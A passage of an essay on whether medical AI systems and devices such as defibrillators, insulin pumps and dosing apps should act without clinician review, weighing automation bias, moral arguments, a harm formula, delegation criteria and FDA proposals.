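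That study answers part of Wachter's objection, but it covers a narrow range of care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what appears to be the same study, says that it looked at simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, in a virtual urgent-care service. The AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. If those patients still needed a physician, the study better supports giving AI the cases it is confident about than removing the physician altogether.

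*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* raises a different problem, that better performance on a task may not make patients healthier. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, where an AI decision-support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it provides little evidence about AI acting alone, but it does show why diagnostic scores are a poor substitute for measuring patient outcomes.

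Other studies find no advantage for AI. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI matched non-expert physicians and was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. According to epocrates, the JAMA authors dismiss the meta-analysis because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Their objection is reasonable because models have improved a great deal, but newer models need testing in real care before anyone can assume they have closed the gap with experts.

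The evidence applies even less to continuous device control. A typical experiment scores a single judgment. A closed-loop insulin pump can correct a small error minutes later, so scoring each judgment separately would exaggerate the harm of its small mistakes. The JAMA paper does cite a device trial, the Stanford voice study, according to Medical Economics. But clinicians supervised the software in that trial, so it can't show that their presence made the results worse.

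Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. His point about consistency is fair, but independent trials are still needed. Physicians have an interest too, since the proposal threatens their work. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

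### Why reviewers miss errors and reject correct decisions

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it adequately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct on only 46% when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

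The way a system presents a case can make its errors harder to see. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a fluent AI summary of a breathless patient's history that leaves out a recent change of medication. The physician spends her time checking what the summary contains and may never look for what is missing. The same could happen with a dosing app that transcribes a spoken glucose value incorrectly. If the reviewer sees only the wrong number, the proposed dose will look sensible.

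**Distrust of algorithms** can lead clinicians to make the opposite mistake. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people tend to reject algorithmic advice, even when they know it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among experts. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them by one measure of accuracy, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight.

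If reviewers were told to trust the device more, they would overturn fewer correct decisions but approve more wrong ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would have the reverse effect. To reduce both kinds of error, reviewers have to get better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones, usually because they know something the device does not.

**Alert fatigue** sets in when people receive so many warnings that they stop giving each one proper attention. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies they reviewed. Many of those overrides were probably correct, but each unnecessary alert gives doctors another reason to dismiss the next.

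Remote monitoring of implants and glucose sensors creates the same problem for a clinic. A 2023 international consensus statement on heart devices recommended at least three full-time staff for every 1,000 patients monitored remotely. If each patient's device sent one alert a month and each alert took ten minutes, each staff member would handle about 16 alerts a day, which would take nearly three hours. If each device sent one alert a week, each staff member would have about 67 a day, which would take 11 hours. Staff would then have to skim or ignore many of them, even if the clinic's policy required a professional to review every one.

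Reviewers can lose skill over months of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

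The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Still, these were experienced doctors, and the change appeared within months. A clinician who reviews insulin doses could similarly approve hundreds of the software's calculations and gradually lose the habit of working one out herself.

### Bainbridge on monitoring reliable machines

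The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both monitoring and emergency control harder for the operator.

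People are bad at monitoring systems that rarely fail because they can't keep their attention for long on something that almost never changes. Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research suggesting that even a motivated person struggles to do so for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed.

Taking over is hard because the operator has had little practice and may not know what the machine has been doing. The situations she has to act in are also likely to be unusual and to call for more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least experience.

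She also noted that if a computer uses more information or works faster than a person can, the person checking its decisions can't repeat its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A nurse watching a closed-loop pump, for example, can see that glucose is falling but could not recalculate every adjustment before the next one arrives.

A clinician on the loop also depends on the device to alert her when something is wrong. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that this is a weak point, because current AI is much worse at recognising its own limits than at answering medical questions. They also warn that information often gets lost when one party hands a patient's case to another.

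### When review helps

Review is most likely to help when the clinician has information the device lacks. A nurse who phones a patient may learn that the patient has stopped eating or started taking steroids, either of which could make the next insulin dose dangerous. If the nurse sees only the readings and the proposed dose, she is repeating the software's work, but less consistently.

The clinician also needs enough time to find the relevant information and act on it. There is time for a phone call when a dose changes every few days, but not before a defibrillator shock.

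Reviewing only doubtful cases can reduce errors even when reviewing every case would add them. The good device from the first table makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. Suppose it flags 50 decisions as doubtful, 12 of them wrong, and the reviewer sees only those. If she is as accurate as before, she catches 6 errors and wrongly overturns about 2 correct decisions, leaving 16 errors, compared with 59 when she reviewed all 1,000 decisions. With more time for each case, she might catch 10 of the 12, which would leave about 12 errors.

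The benefit of review depends on how well the device flags its likely errors. If it picked 50 decisions at random, about one would be wrong, and review would raise the total number of errors to roughly 22. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for X-rays, with AI reading the cases in which it is confident and clinicians reading the rest. Pan and colleagues would also select cases by how severe and reversible the harm could be, and by whether the software may work less well for the patient's group.

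In the example, 8 of the 20 errors never reach the reviewer because the device detects no problem with them. A glucose sensor that always reads too high could cause such errors. The only sign may be the patient's report that she feels shaky, so she needs a way to get her case reviewed even when the device has not flagged it.

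## What are the moral arguments for and against leaving the clinician out?

A patient might have a claim to clinician review even if it adds errors, and she might reasonably give it up even if it prevents some. Error rates can't settle either point, so both sides also rely on moral arguments, four for letting devices act alone and four against. Defenders of these arguments rarely set them out as numbered premises, but doing so makes the doubtful steps easier to find.

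### A duty to use the better decision-maker

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a duty to follow them unless something overrides it. A general practitioner who can't interpret a scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, and they think the specialist should treat a better AI system the same way. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) suggests that failing to use such a system might come to look like negligence. Applied to devices that act alone, the argument runs:

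1. Clinicians should use the most reliable available way of deciding each patient's treatment.
2. For some decisions, a device is more reliable than a clinician.
3. Letting a clinician change the device's decisions makes them less reliable.
4. Therefore, the device should make those decisions alone.

Bjerring and Busch need only the first two premises, because their doctor stays involved and agrees with the machine's output. The third premise, which Emanuel and his co-authors asserted in JAMA, is false when the reviewer has important information that the device lacks.

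*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors have authority over treatment only because it serves patients, so they can't defend that authority for its own sake if something else serves patients better. But the paper also holds that a doctor may depart from an AI recommendation when she has reasons to think it wrong for her patient, and that doctors still need this freedom because of AI's current limits.

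The second premise is weaker than it looks, because "more reliable" usually describes an average. Suppose a dosing device is right 97% of the time for most patients, but only 30% of the time for those who have just started steroids, because it has no record of the change. If these patients make up 4% of the total, the device is right 94% of the time overall. A nurse who is right 85% of the time in both groups is less reliable on average, but when she knows that a patient has started steroids, she is nearly three times as likely as the device to be right.

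Bjerring and Busch report that an AI system that referred patients with eye disease had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The differences between the AI and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patients' histories and notes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when to defer, which fits such cases. On this account, a person should weigh the AI's output together with everything else she knows, even if the AI is generally more accurate.

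*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* objects more broadly that doctors treat individuals rather than populations, so even a system with 90% accuracy harms a significant number of people. On its own, this argument would also count against doctors, since one with 80% accuracy would harm more people. The objection holds only if someone can tell which patients the average doesn't fit.

The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. A clinician's feeling that a patient is different is therefore a poor reason to overrule a well-tested device. The nurse in the example has a much better reason, because she can name the drug that makes her patient different.

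### When waiting for review could kill

Anyone who implants a defibrillator or puts an AED on an airport wall accepts some version of this argument in practice:

1. Some conditions kill or disable a patient before a clinician could review her case.
2. For some of these conditions, a device can give a treatment in time that will probably do more good than harm.
3. A rule that requires review first would stop her from getting the treatment in time.
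4. Knowingly stopping a patient from getting such a treatment is morally equivalent to refusing to treat her.
5. Therefore, insisting on review in these cases amounts to refusing treatment.

With automated external defibrillators (AEDs), clinician review could do much more harm than good. A perfect reviewer who took one minute per case would have caught all 44 of the mistaken shock recommendations that Zijlstra and colleagues counted, but would also have delayed each of the 1,047 correct ones by a minute, when a few minutes can determine whether a patient survives.

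One could reply to the fourth premise that a person who insists on review wants the patient to live, while a person who refuses to treat her has decided against saving her. Their motives do differ, but that does little for the patient if whoever wrote the review rule could foresee the result. The reply is stronger when the patient herself has refused treatment. If she is near the end of life and has asked her doctor to switch off her defibrillator's shocks, withholding them respects her decision.

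The first premise, that there is no time for review, needs the most care because people can sincerely misjudge how urgent a treatment is, as cardiologists did with some fast heart rhythms before the MADIT-RIT trial. A maker who relies on it should have to show what happens when the device waits. There is usually time to review an insulin dose that changes every few days.

Nothing in the argument excuses anyone from examining the decision afterwards, when delay no longer matters.

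### Patients who have no clinician

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes London's view that a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives" must be a central concern. London was writing about diagnostic algorithms, but the same principle supports an argument about access:

1. A fair judgement of a device compares it with the care that its patients would otherwise get.
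2. Many patients would not otherwise have a clinician review their treatment in any useful time.
3. For some of these patients, the device gives better results than the care they now get.
4. Therefore, the lack of clinician review is not a good enough reason to deny them the device.

The Stanford trial of voice-based insulin dosing illustrates the third premise. A careful nurse would adjust doses better than the software, but that does little to help a patient whose dose has been too low for months if no nurse is going to call.

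The second premise is harder to accept when the person stating it is responsible for the shortage. A passer-by who finds someone collapsed in an airport can't provide a cardiologist, but a health system that has just closed its diabetes nursing service could have kept the nurses. Its managers shouldn't treat their absence as unavoidable.

Suppose a clinic pays $300 a year per patient for dosing software for 400 patients, and could employ a nurse for the same $120,000. If the nurse spends 30 hours a week on the phone and each call takes 15 minutes, she can call each patient once every three weeks or a little longer. The clinic should compare the software with those calls when deciding how to spend the money, but a patient who has to decide today is right to compare it with waiting four months for her next appointment.

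The best reply for the device is that patients shouldn't have to stay ill while they wait for the health system to be reformed. That seems right, and it justifies offering the software now, but not giving up on hiring the nurse. The clinic should repeat the comparison whenever its budget or the technology changes.

### Freedom from constant self-management

This argument generalises from the relief that some users of do-it-yourself insulin systems describe:

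1. Managing a chronic illness by hand takes time, sleep and attention.
2. Other things being equal, a person is freer when she can spend these on what she cares about.
3. A device that acts alone takes over much of the work and leaves her in control of what matters to her.
4. Therefore, such a device can make her freer.

The first two premises are close to obvious to anyone who has woken at night to check a child's glucose. The third is true of only some devices. A pump can spare a patient calculations but leave her to deal with alarms, charging and lost connections. It may also keep her to a target that its maker chose. But if she can switch off the automation, she can reverse her choice to hand the work over, much as a person who hires an accountant stays in charge of her money. Someone with an implanted defibrillator can't easily reverse that choice, so her freedom depends more on what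 she understood and agreed to before the operation.

The argument from relief from self-management is also less about clinicians than it seems, because an insulin pump mostly relieves the patient. If a nurse could approve every adjustment instantly and without contacting the patient, the patient would have the same freedom. Review limits her freedom only when it makes her wait, answer calls or attend appointments. Patients using the Stanford software averaged 7.3 dose changes over eight weeks, so a ten-minute call about each would have taken 73 minutes in total. Some patients would resent that, and others would welcome the conversation. Relief from self-management is a strong reason to leave the clinician out for pumps and a fairly weak one for dosing apps.

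### Facts that the device can't measure

The first objection starts from the limits of the device's data:

1. A device decides from what it measures and what people enter.
2. The right treatment sometimes depends on another fact.
3. The device can't notice that this fact is missing.
4. A clinician who reviewed the case would notice.
5. Therefore, a clinician should review the device's decisions.

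*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* relies on the second premise when it argues that general rules can't cover every patient, so doctors must be free to depart from them. *Relational ethics and structural epistemic injustice of AI* warns that decision-support systems can also leave out what patients know about their daily lives and how they cope with illness. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) notes that machine-learning systems often do worse in a new hospital, tend to be overconfident, and can learn dangerous associations when their training data lack context.

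In a well-known example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. Hospitals typically sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would therefore have endangered patients with asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who died under standard care, which is what its data recorded. He argues that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, so regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

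This helps with the third premise, and so does careful design. UpDoc, for instance, locks when a patient reports a symptom that her plan doesn't cover. But no design can make a device respond to a fact that isn't reflected in its data.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* notes that people expect clinicians to spot mismatches, although time pressure may make them more prone to automation bias. A reviewer also can't notice a fact that nobody has given her. Suppose that 10 patients in a batch of 1,000 insulin decisions have stopped eating:

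- A nurse who checks only the readings and proposed doses will probably find none of them.
- A nurse who phones everybody for ten minutes might find 8, but the calls would take 167 hours.
- Software that asks every patient "Are you eating normally?" might find 6 and pass them to the nurse, who could phone them all within an hour.

The remaining 4 patients still matter, and the objection is strongest where such misses are common or very dangerous. It is weak for an AED, because once the device has correctly detected ventricular fibrillation, very little about the patient's life, other than an earlier decision to refuse a shock, would change whether she should get one.

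### Values that no measurement settles

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, developed this objection by studying Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors by disease-free survival. This ranking favoured longer life over, say, fewer months of nausea. She objected that these values were fixed, weren't stated openly, and didn't come from the patient. Doctors and patients could discuss the list, but only after the system had ranked the treatments by somebody else's priorities.

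1. The best treatment often depends on how a patient weighs one good against another.
2. No measurement of her body shows how she weighs them.
3. A device that chooses her treatment has to apply some weighting.
4. Her own weighting should determine the choice.
5. Therefore, a device should not make such choices alone.

Even glucose control involves a choice of this sort. Suppose these are one patient's results with two different targets (the numbers are invented):

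| Target | Time in range | Time too low | Time too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 mg/dL | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| 130 mg/dL | 70% | 1% | 29% |

Lowering the target from 130 to 110 removes 7 points of high glucose and adds 2 points of low glucose. If an hour of low glucose is w times as bad for the patient as an hour of high glucose, the lower target is better only if w is below 3.5 (7 > 2w). Two patients with identical glucose readings could therefore choose different targets. Someone who lives alone and drives for a living might put w at 5 and choose 130, while someone who worries more about losing her sight in thirty years might put it at 2 and choose 110.

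In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replies to McDougall that she overlooks machine learning's potential to personalise treatment and fails to distinguish giving advice from making decisions. The second point is a fair defence of Watson, since a doctor and patient could reject its advice. It doesn't defend a device that acts alone, because nobody then decides whether to follow the device's choice. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall denies that she opposes medical AI in general and maintains that it creates both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

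McDougall calls for "value-flexible" design, in which the patient's own priorities drive the system's choices. This is also the best reply to the objection, because its conclusion doesn't follow if the device can apply the patient's own weighting. A pump that offers a range of targets already does so crudely. Clinicians aren't automatically better at it, either. McDougall accepts that many doctors fail to involve patients properly, and a doctor who always chooses the lower target imposes their own values just as a fixed algorithm would.

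But setting values in advance assumes that the patient already knows their own values. *What is clinical medicine* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a "deliberative model" in which the doctor helps the patient work out, through discussion, which health-related values to pursue. (Ezekiel Emanuel, who developed the model with Linda Emanuel, is also the first author of the JAMA paper that would remove doctors from many decisions.) On this view, a questionnaire before treatment can miss values that the patient would reach only by talking them through.

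In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) imagine a 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants a third treatment, whatever the odds, after two have failed. An AI agent could recommend palliative care against his wishes, or give him the treatment and hasten his death. They propose storing a profile of each patient's preferences, but say that it needs updating as circumstances change and that a person should step in before high-risk or irreversible treatment.

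Choosing a glucose target differs from the cancer patient's choice partly because it is repeated. A pump user who dislikes the results of her target can change it next week, and after a few months she'll have a good idea of what she prefers. The cancer patient chooses once, in a situation he has never been in before. Advance settings therefore answer the objection fairly well for small, repeated decisions but badly for large ones that a patient can't undo.

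### Trust, reasons and the right to a human decision

Some people would object to a device acting alone even if it measured everything relevant and applied the patient's own values. They want a person to make the decision and to answer for it.

1. A patient has a right to a decision from someone who can understand her and answer to her for it.
2. A device can't understand her or answer to her in the way that this right requires.
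3. When a device acts alone, no such person makes the decision.
4. Therefore, a device that acts alone violates her right.

Hatherley's 2020 paper gives the most developed case for the second premise. He distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her to. A man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Some philosophers think trust adds the other person's goodwill to reliance, while others think it adds an obligation that she takes on and can be blamed for neglecting. AI systems have no goodwill and can't bear obligations, so Hatherley concludes that patients can rely on them but can't trust them.

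He concludes that patients who come to depend on AI may lose a valuable kind of relationship, but he doesn't claim that this gives anyone a right to a human decision. He also sets aside trust in institutions, which leaves room for a reply to the third premise. Patients can trust the cardiologist who programmed their defibrillator, and blame her if she chose the settings carelessly, while only relying on the device. The problem of the responsibility gap is whether somebody is always answerable in this way.

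Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm claim that patients have a right to refuse some uses of machine learning in their care, and Hatherley's 2024 paper describes two versions of their proposal. The strong version lets a patient refuse any diagnosis or treatment planning that involves machine learning. The weak version lets her refuse only what a system does entirely by itself, so it is the relevant one for devices that act alone. Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a patient's right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of important institutions. Hatherley objects that such a right would let patients refuse far too much, including the "managed care" that insurers use to control costs.

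The objection seems right, but the weak version could rest on something more ordinary. A patient may simply want someone she can question and argue with. A right to refuse also doesn't ban anything, since patients who prefer the device can still have it. Its practical weakness is that a clinic with no clinician to spare can offer a patient who refuses only a long wait. (Whether the law gives patients a right to human intervention is a separate question.)

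People want a human to decide partly because they want reasons for the decision. London argues that medicine has never depended on explanations as much as critics of AI suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed otherwise. London would rather test whether a treatment or an algorithm works, and he thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models leads to avoidable deaths.

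Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. The gain in team accuracy disappears when the device acts alone, though an explanation could still help whoever investigates afterwards. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, is closer to London's view and argues that rigorous validation can give patients and doctors much of what they need from an explanation. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all unexplained medical AI.

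Many devices that already act alone follow fixed rules, so their decisions can be explained. The dispute about explanation will matter more if makers replace these rules with ones learned from data.

London's argument is a good answer to a patient who asks how anyone knows that the device works, but it doesn't help much with other questions. Someone who receives a needless shock at work may want to know why her doctor chose settings that made it more likely, and whether the doctor will change them. She can't learn this from an accuracy figure, but her doctor can explain it after the shock. *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* likewise argues that patients should be able to get explanations and challenge decisions on request, without an obligation to explain every decision. That is the only workable arrangement for a device that makes hundreds of decisions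 a day.

So the first premise is too strong if it means that a person must make each decision beforehand. A weaker claim still holds, that the patient should be able to reach a person who understands what happened, can explain it and has the authority to change it.

### Cost pressure and two-tier care

The last objection concerns what happens after a safe and narrow permission:

1. A device that acts alone usually costs less than a clinician's time.
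2. Once a device has permission for a narrow task, the people who pay for care have a reason to extend it.
3. Patients with little money or influence are least able to insist on a clinician.
4. Therefore, narrow permissions will tend to widen until poorer patients have only machines.
5. Therefore, we should not grant even the narrow ones.

Bisson and colleagues fear that AI agents could favour cheaper treatments and shift healthcare towards cost containment. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, found related concerns among 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but their worries included alienation, lower standards of care and unequal access. The researchers chose participants for the variety of their views, so the study can't show how common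 these worries are.

The step from the first three premises to the fourth is a prediction, and it is easy to overestimate the likelihood of a chain of events. For example, dosing software might get permission to adjust one insulin, then all diabetes drugs, then drugs for other conditions, and managers might finally dismiss the nurses. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all four would be about 24%, which is far from inevitable but high enough to plan for.

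Past experience is mixed on whether device permissions widen over time. Implanted defibrillators came to treat more rhythms than the first model did, but largely for medical reasons, and MADIT-RIT later supported narrowing their treatment zones again. Prescribing software may face stronger financial pressure to widen its permissions. According to Bisson and colleagues, the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025, would recognise AI systems as prescribing practitioners. The bill shows that some legislators already want to go well beyond adjusting doses, though it doesn't prove that permissions will widen.

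The best reply is that refusing the device doesn't give a poor patient a doctor and may leave her with neither, while richer patients keep their doctors and buy the technology as well. Participants in Townsend and colleagues' study also worried that some people would be unable to use medical AI because of cost, language, disability or lack of technical skill. Poorer patients can therefore lose out either by not getting the device or by having no care besides the device.

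Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask what care looks like when clinicians deal with data as much as with people. The answer will depend partly on what managers do with the time that devices save. Suppose software saves a nurse ten hours a week. She could spend them visiting patients who can't use the app, in which case the people with the least access gain the most. But if her employer cuts her hours or doubles her list, those patients may lose the only clinician who knew them. The device is the same in both cases, so the objection to leaving the clinician out is better aimed at the terms on which the device is allowed to act alone. Regulators and insurers could limit that permission to one task, require new evidence before extending it, and make access to a clinician a condition of payment.

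### Which objections oppose all delegation

Each objection has an absolute version that would rule out any device acting alone, and a limited version that rules out only some uses.

| Objection | Absolute version | Limited version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts the device can't measure | No device may act if any relevant fact might be missing | Don't delegate decisions that often turn on facts the device can't get |
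| Values | No device may apply values to a patient's treatment | Don't let a device apply hidden or fixed values, or make large irreversible choices between values |
| Human decision | A person must make every decision beforehand | Someone must be able to explain and change what the device does, and patients may refuse it where a person could decide instead |
| Widening permissions | Any permission is too dangerous to grant | Keep permissions narrow and don't let them replace access to a clinician |

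The AED is a difficult case for the absolute versions. It can miss relevant facts, it applies someone's view of which risks are worth taking, and no clinician approves its shocks. Anyone who accepts any of the first three absolute versions should therefore want AEDs removed, even though some people would die who could have been saved. Few critics of medical AI would accept that, so most presumably hold something closer to the limited versions.

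The absolute version of the fourth objection could pass this test, since a critic could argue that AEDs were safe to permit only because nobody could save much money by extending the permission. But it would also rule out automated insulin pumps, which have helped patients for years without replacing diabetes clinics. To make the objection convincing, the critic would have to show that no rule or contract could keep a permission narrow.

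## Which clinical decisions can reasonably be delegated?

Whether to delegate a decision depends on how much harm a clinician's review would prevent and how much harm the wait for it would do. Four quantities are enough for a first comparison:

- *d* is the device's error rate when it acts alone.
- *r* is the error rate when a clinician reviews each decision first.
- *H* is the average harm from an error.
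- *W* is the average harm from waiting for the review.

When the device acts alone, the expected harm per decision is d × H. With review it is r × H + W. Acting alone therefore does less harm when d × H < r × H + W, or:

- (d − r) × H < W

The left side is the harm that review prevents by removing errors, and the right side is the harm caused by the delay. If the reviewer adds more errors than she removes, the left side is negative, and the device does less harm by acting alone even when the delay is harmless.

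### A shock and a repeat prescription

The numbers in these two cases are invented. Suppose 1,000 people are in ventricular fibrillation and a device wrongly withholds the shock from 4% of them. A cardiologist reviewing the device's decisions remotely would cut this to 1%, but she needs a minute per patient, and each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Even if every missed shock caused a death, her review would save 30 lives (0.03 × 1,000) and lose 50 (0.05 × 1,000). She would have to decide within 36 seconds to break even. Some of these patients would die despite a prompt shock, so review would save fewer than 30 lives, which makes the case for delegation stronger.

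Suppose a woman has used the same blood-pressure tablet for two years and has a week's supply left. Software wrongly renews 2% of such prescriptions, for instance because it doesn't know that the patient has started fainting, and clinician review would cut this to 1%. If a wrong renewal causes five days of illness on average, review prevents (0.02 − 0.01) × 5 = 0.05 days of illness per prescription. Hardly anyone runs out of tablets while waiting, so W, the average harm from waiting, is only 0.01 days. Review therefore prevents a net 40 days of illness for every 1,000 renewals.

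The clinic could bring W close to zero by starting the review a week earlier, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer finds errors. If a doctor signs sixty renewals at the end of the day without opening the records, her review delays the renewals without lowering the software's error rate.

Better software can also change whether review is worth the wait. Suppose the software renews prescriptions only for patients with recent normal blood tests, well-controlled blood pressure and no new symptoms, and sends everyone else to a clinician. Among the patients it handles itself, the error rate might be 0.6% without review and 0.5% with it. Review would then prevent 0.005 days of illness per prescription, which is less than the 0.01 days lost to waiting.

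### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, so it can favour a device that works poorly for a minority of patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to ask which patients are harmed by a tool's errors. It reports that pulse oximeters miss low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Suppose an automatic controller adjusts oxygen for 1,000 patients, and the oximeter reads too high for 100 of them. (These numbers are invented too.)

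| | Errors acting alone | Errors with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 patients with accurate readings | 9 | 18 |
| 100 patients with readings that are too high | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 21 |

Letting the device act alone leads to fewer errors overall, but more than triples them for the 100 patients with inaccurate readings. If clinicians reviewed only the decisions about those patients, there would be 12 errors, fewer than under either policy. The clinic would first have to identify those patients by comparing each patient's oximeter reading with a blood sample.

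The formula also leaves out consent, including a dying patient's refusal of further shocks. People also disagree about what H should include. A higher dose of a blood-pressure drug may lower a patient's risk of stroke but make her dizzy whenever she stands up. Her doctor may count only the stroke risk, while she spends her days gardening and minds the dizziness a great deal.

Clinicians' time is also left out, unless W includes the harm to other patients who have to wait. At three minutes each, 1,000 renewals take 50 hours that clinicians could have spent with those patients.

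### Eight criteria

Nobody can know the exact values of d, r, H and W for a new device, but some features of a decision make delegation likely to do more good than harm.

- *Urgency.* The patient would come to harm before a clinician could review the decision. This makes W large.
- *Reversibility.* Somebody can undo the decision or its effects. A patient can take sugar after slightly too much insulin, but a surgeon can't put back a healthy organ.
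- *A narrow range of actions.* A defibrillator can wait, pace or shock, so engineers can test all three thoroughly. They can't do this for software that may choose any drug at any dose. The dentistry framework with six levels of autonomy makes a similar point by tying delegated functions to a defined "clinical operating domain".
- *Reliable measurement.* The device measures what matters to the treatment, measures it accurately, and stops when essential data are missing or out of date.
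- *Quick feedback on error.* A mistake that does a little harm every day does 90 times as much if it takes three months to notice instead of one day.
- *A safe fallback.* The patient remains reasonably safe when the device can no longer work properly.
- *Evidence in similar patients.* Without it, nobody knows the error rate for the people who will use the device.
- *Little dispute over values.* Well-informed patients would mostly want the same thing, or each patient can set her own priorities beforehand.

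A sepsis alarm shows why evidence has to come from similar patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abdelqader and colleagues report that in an independent test at one large academic centre, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff could ignore a false alert, but if the software had also started treatment, they would have had to discover and stop each mistake.

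The criteria affect one another, so they can't be added up into a score. Great urgency can make up for poor reversibility, which is why defibrillators are acceptable even though a shock can't be undone. Urgency makes up for poor measurement only when the patient would almost certainly die or suffer serious harm if the device did nothing. Quick feedback is of little use if it comes from the same faulty sensor that caused the error. If patients deeply disagree about what they want, more accurate measurement won't resolve the disagreement.

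### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026, the FDA suggested a simpler way to judge risk for medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy, describes two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, with levels ranging from general information to advice that directs someone to act, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

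The examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show how the two axes work together.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust basal insulin |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

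Advice can be high-risk even when a person carries it out. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA regards advice as more directive the more specific and personal it is, whether or not it contains a word like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. For example, an app that displays "People with your readings usually take 24 units. Talk to your doctor" still gives the patient a specific number of units to take.

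The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A conversation may also drift from general facts about insulin to an instruction.

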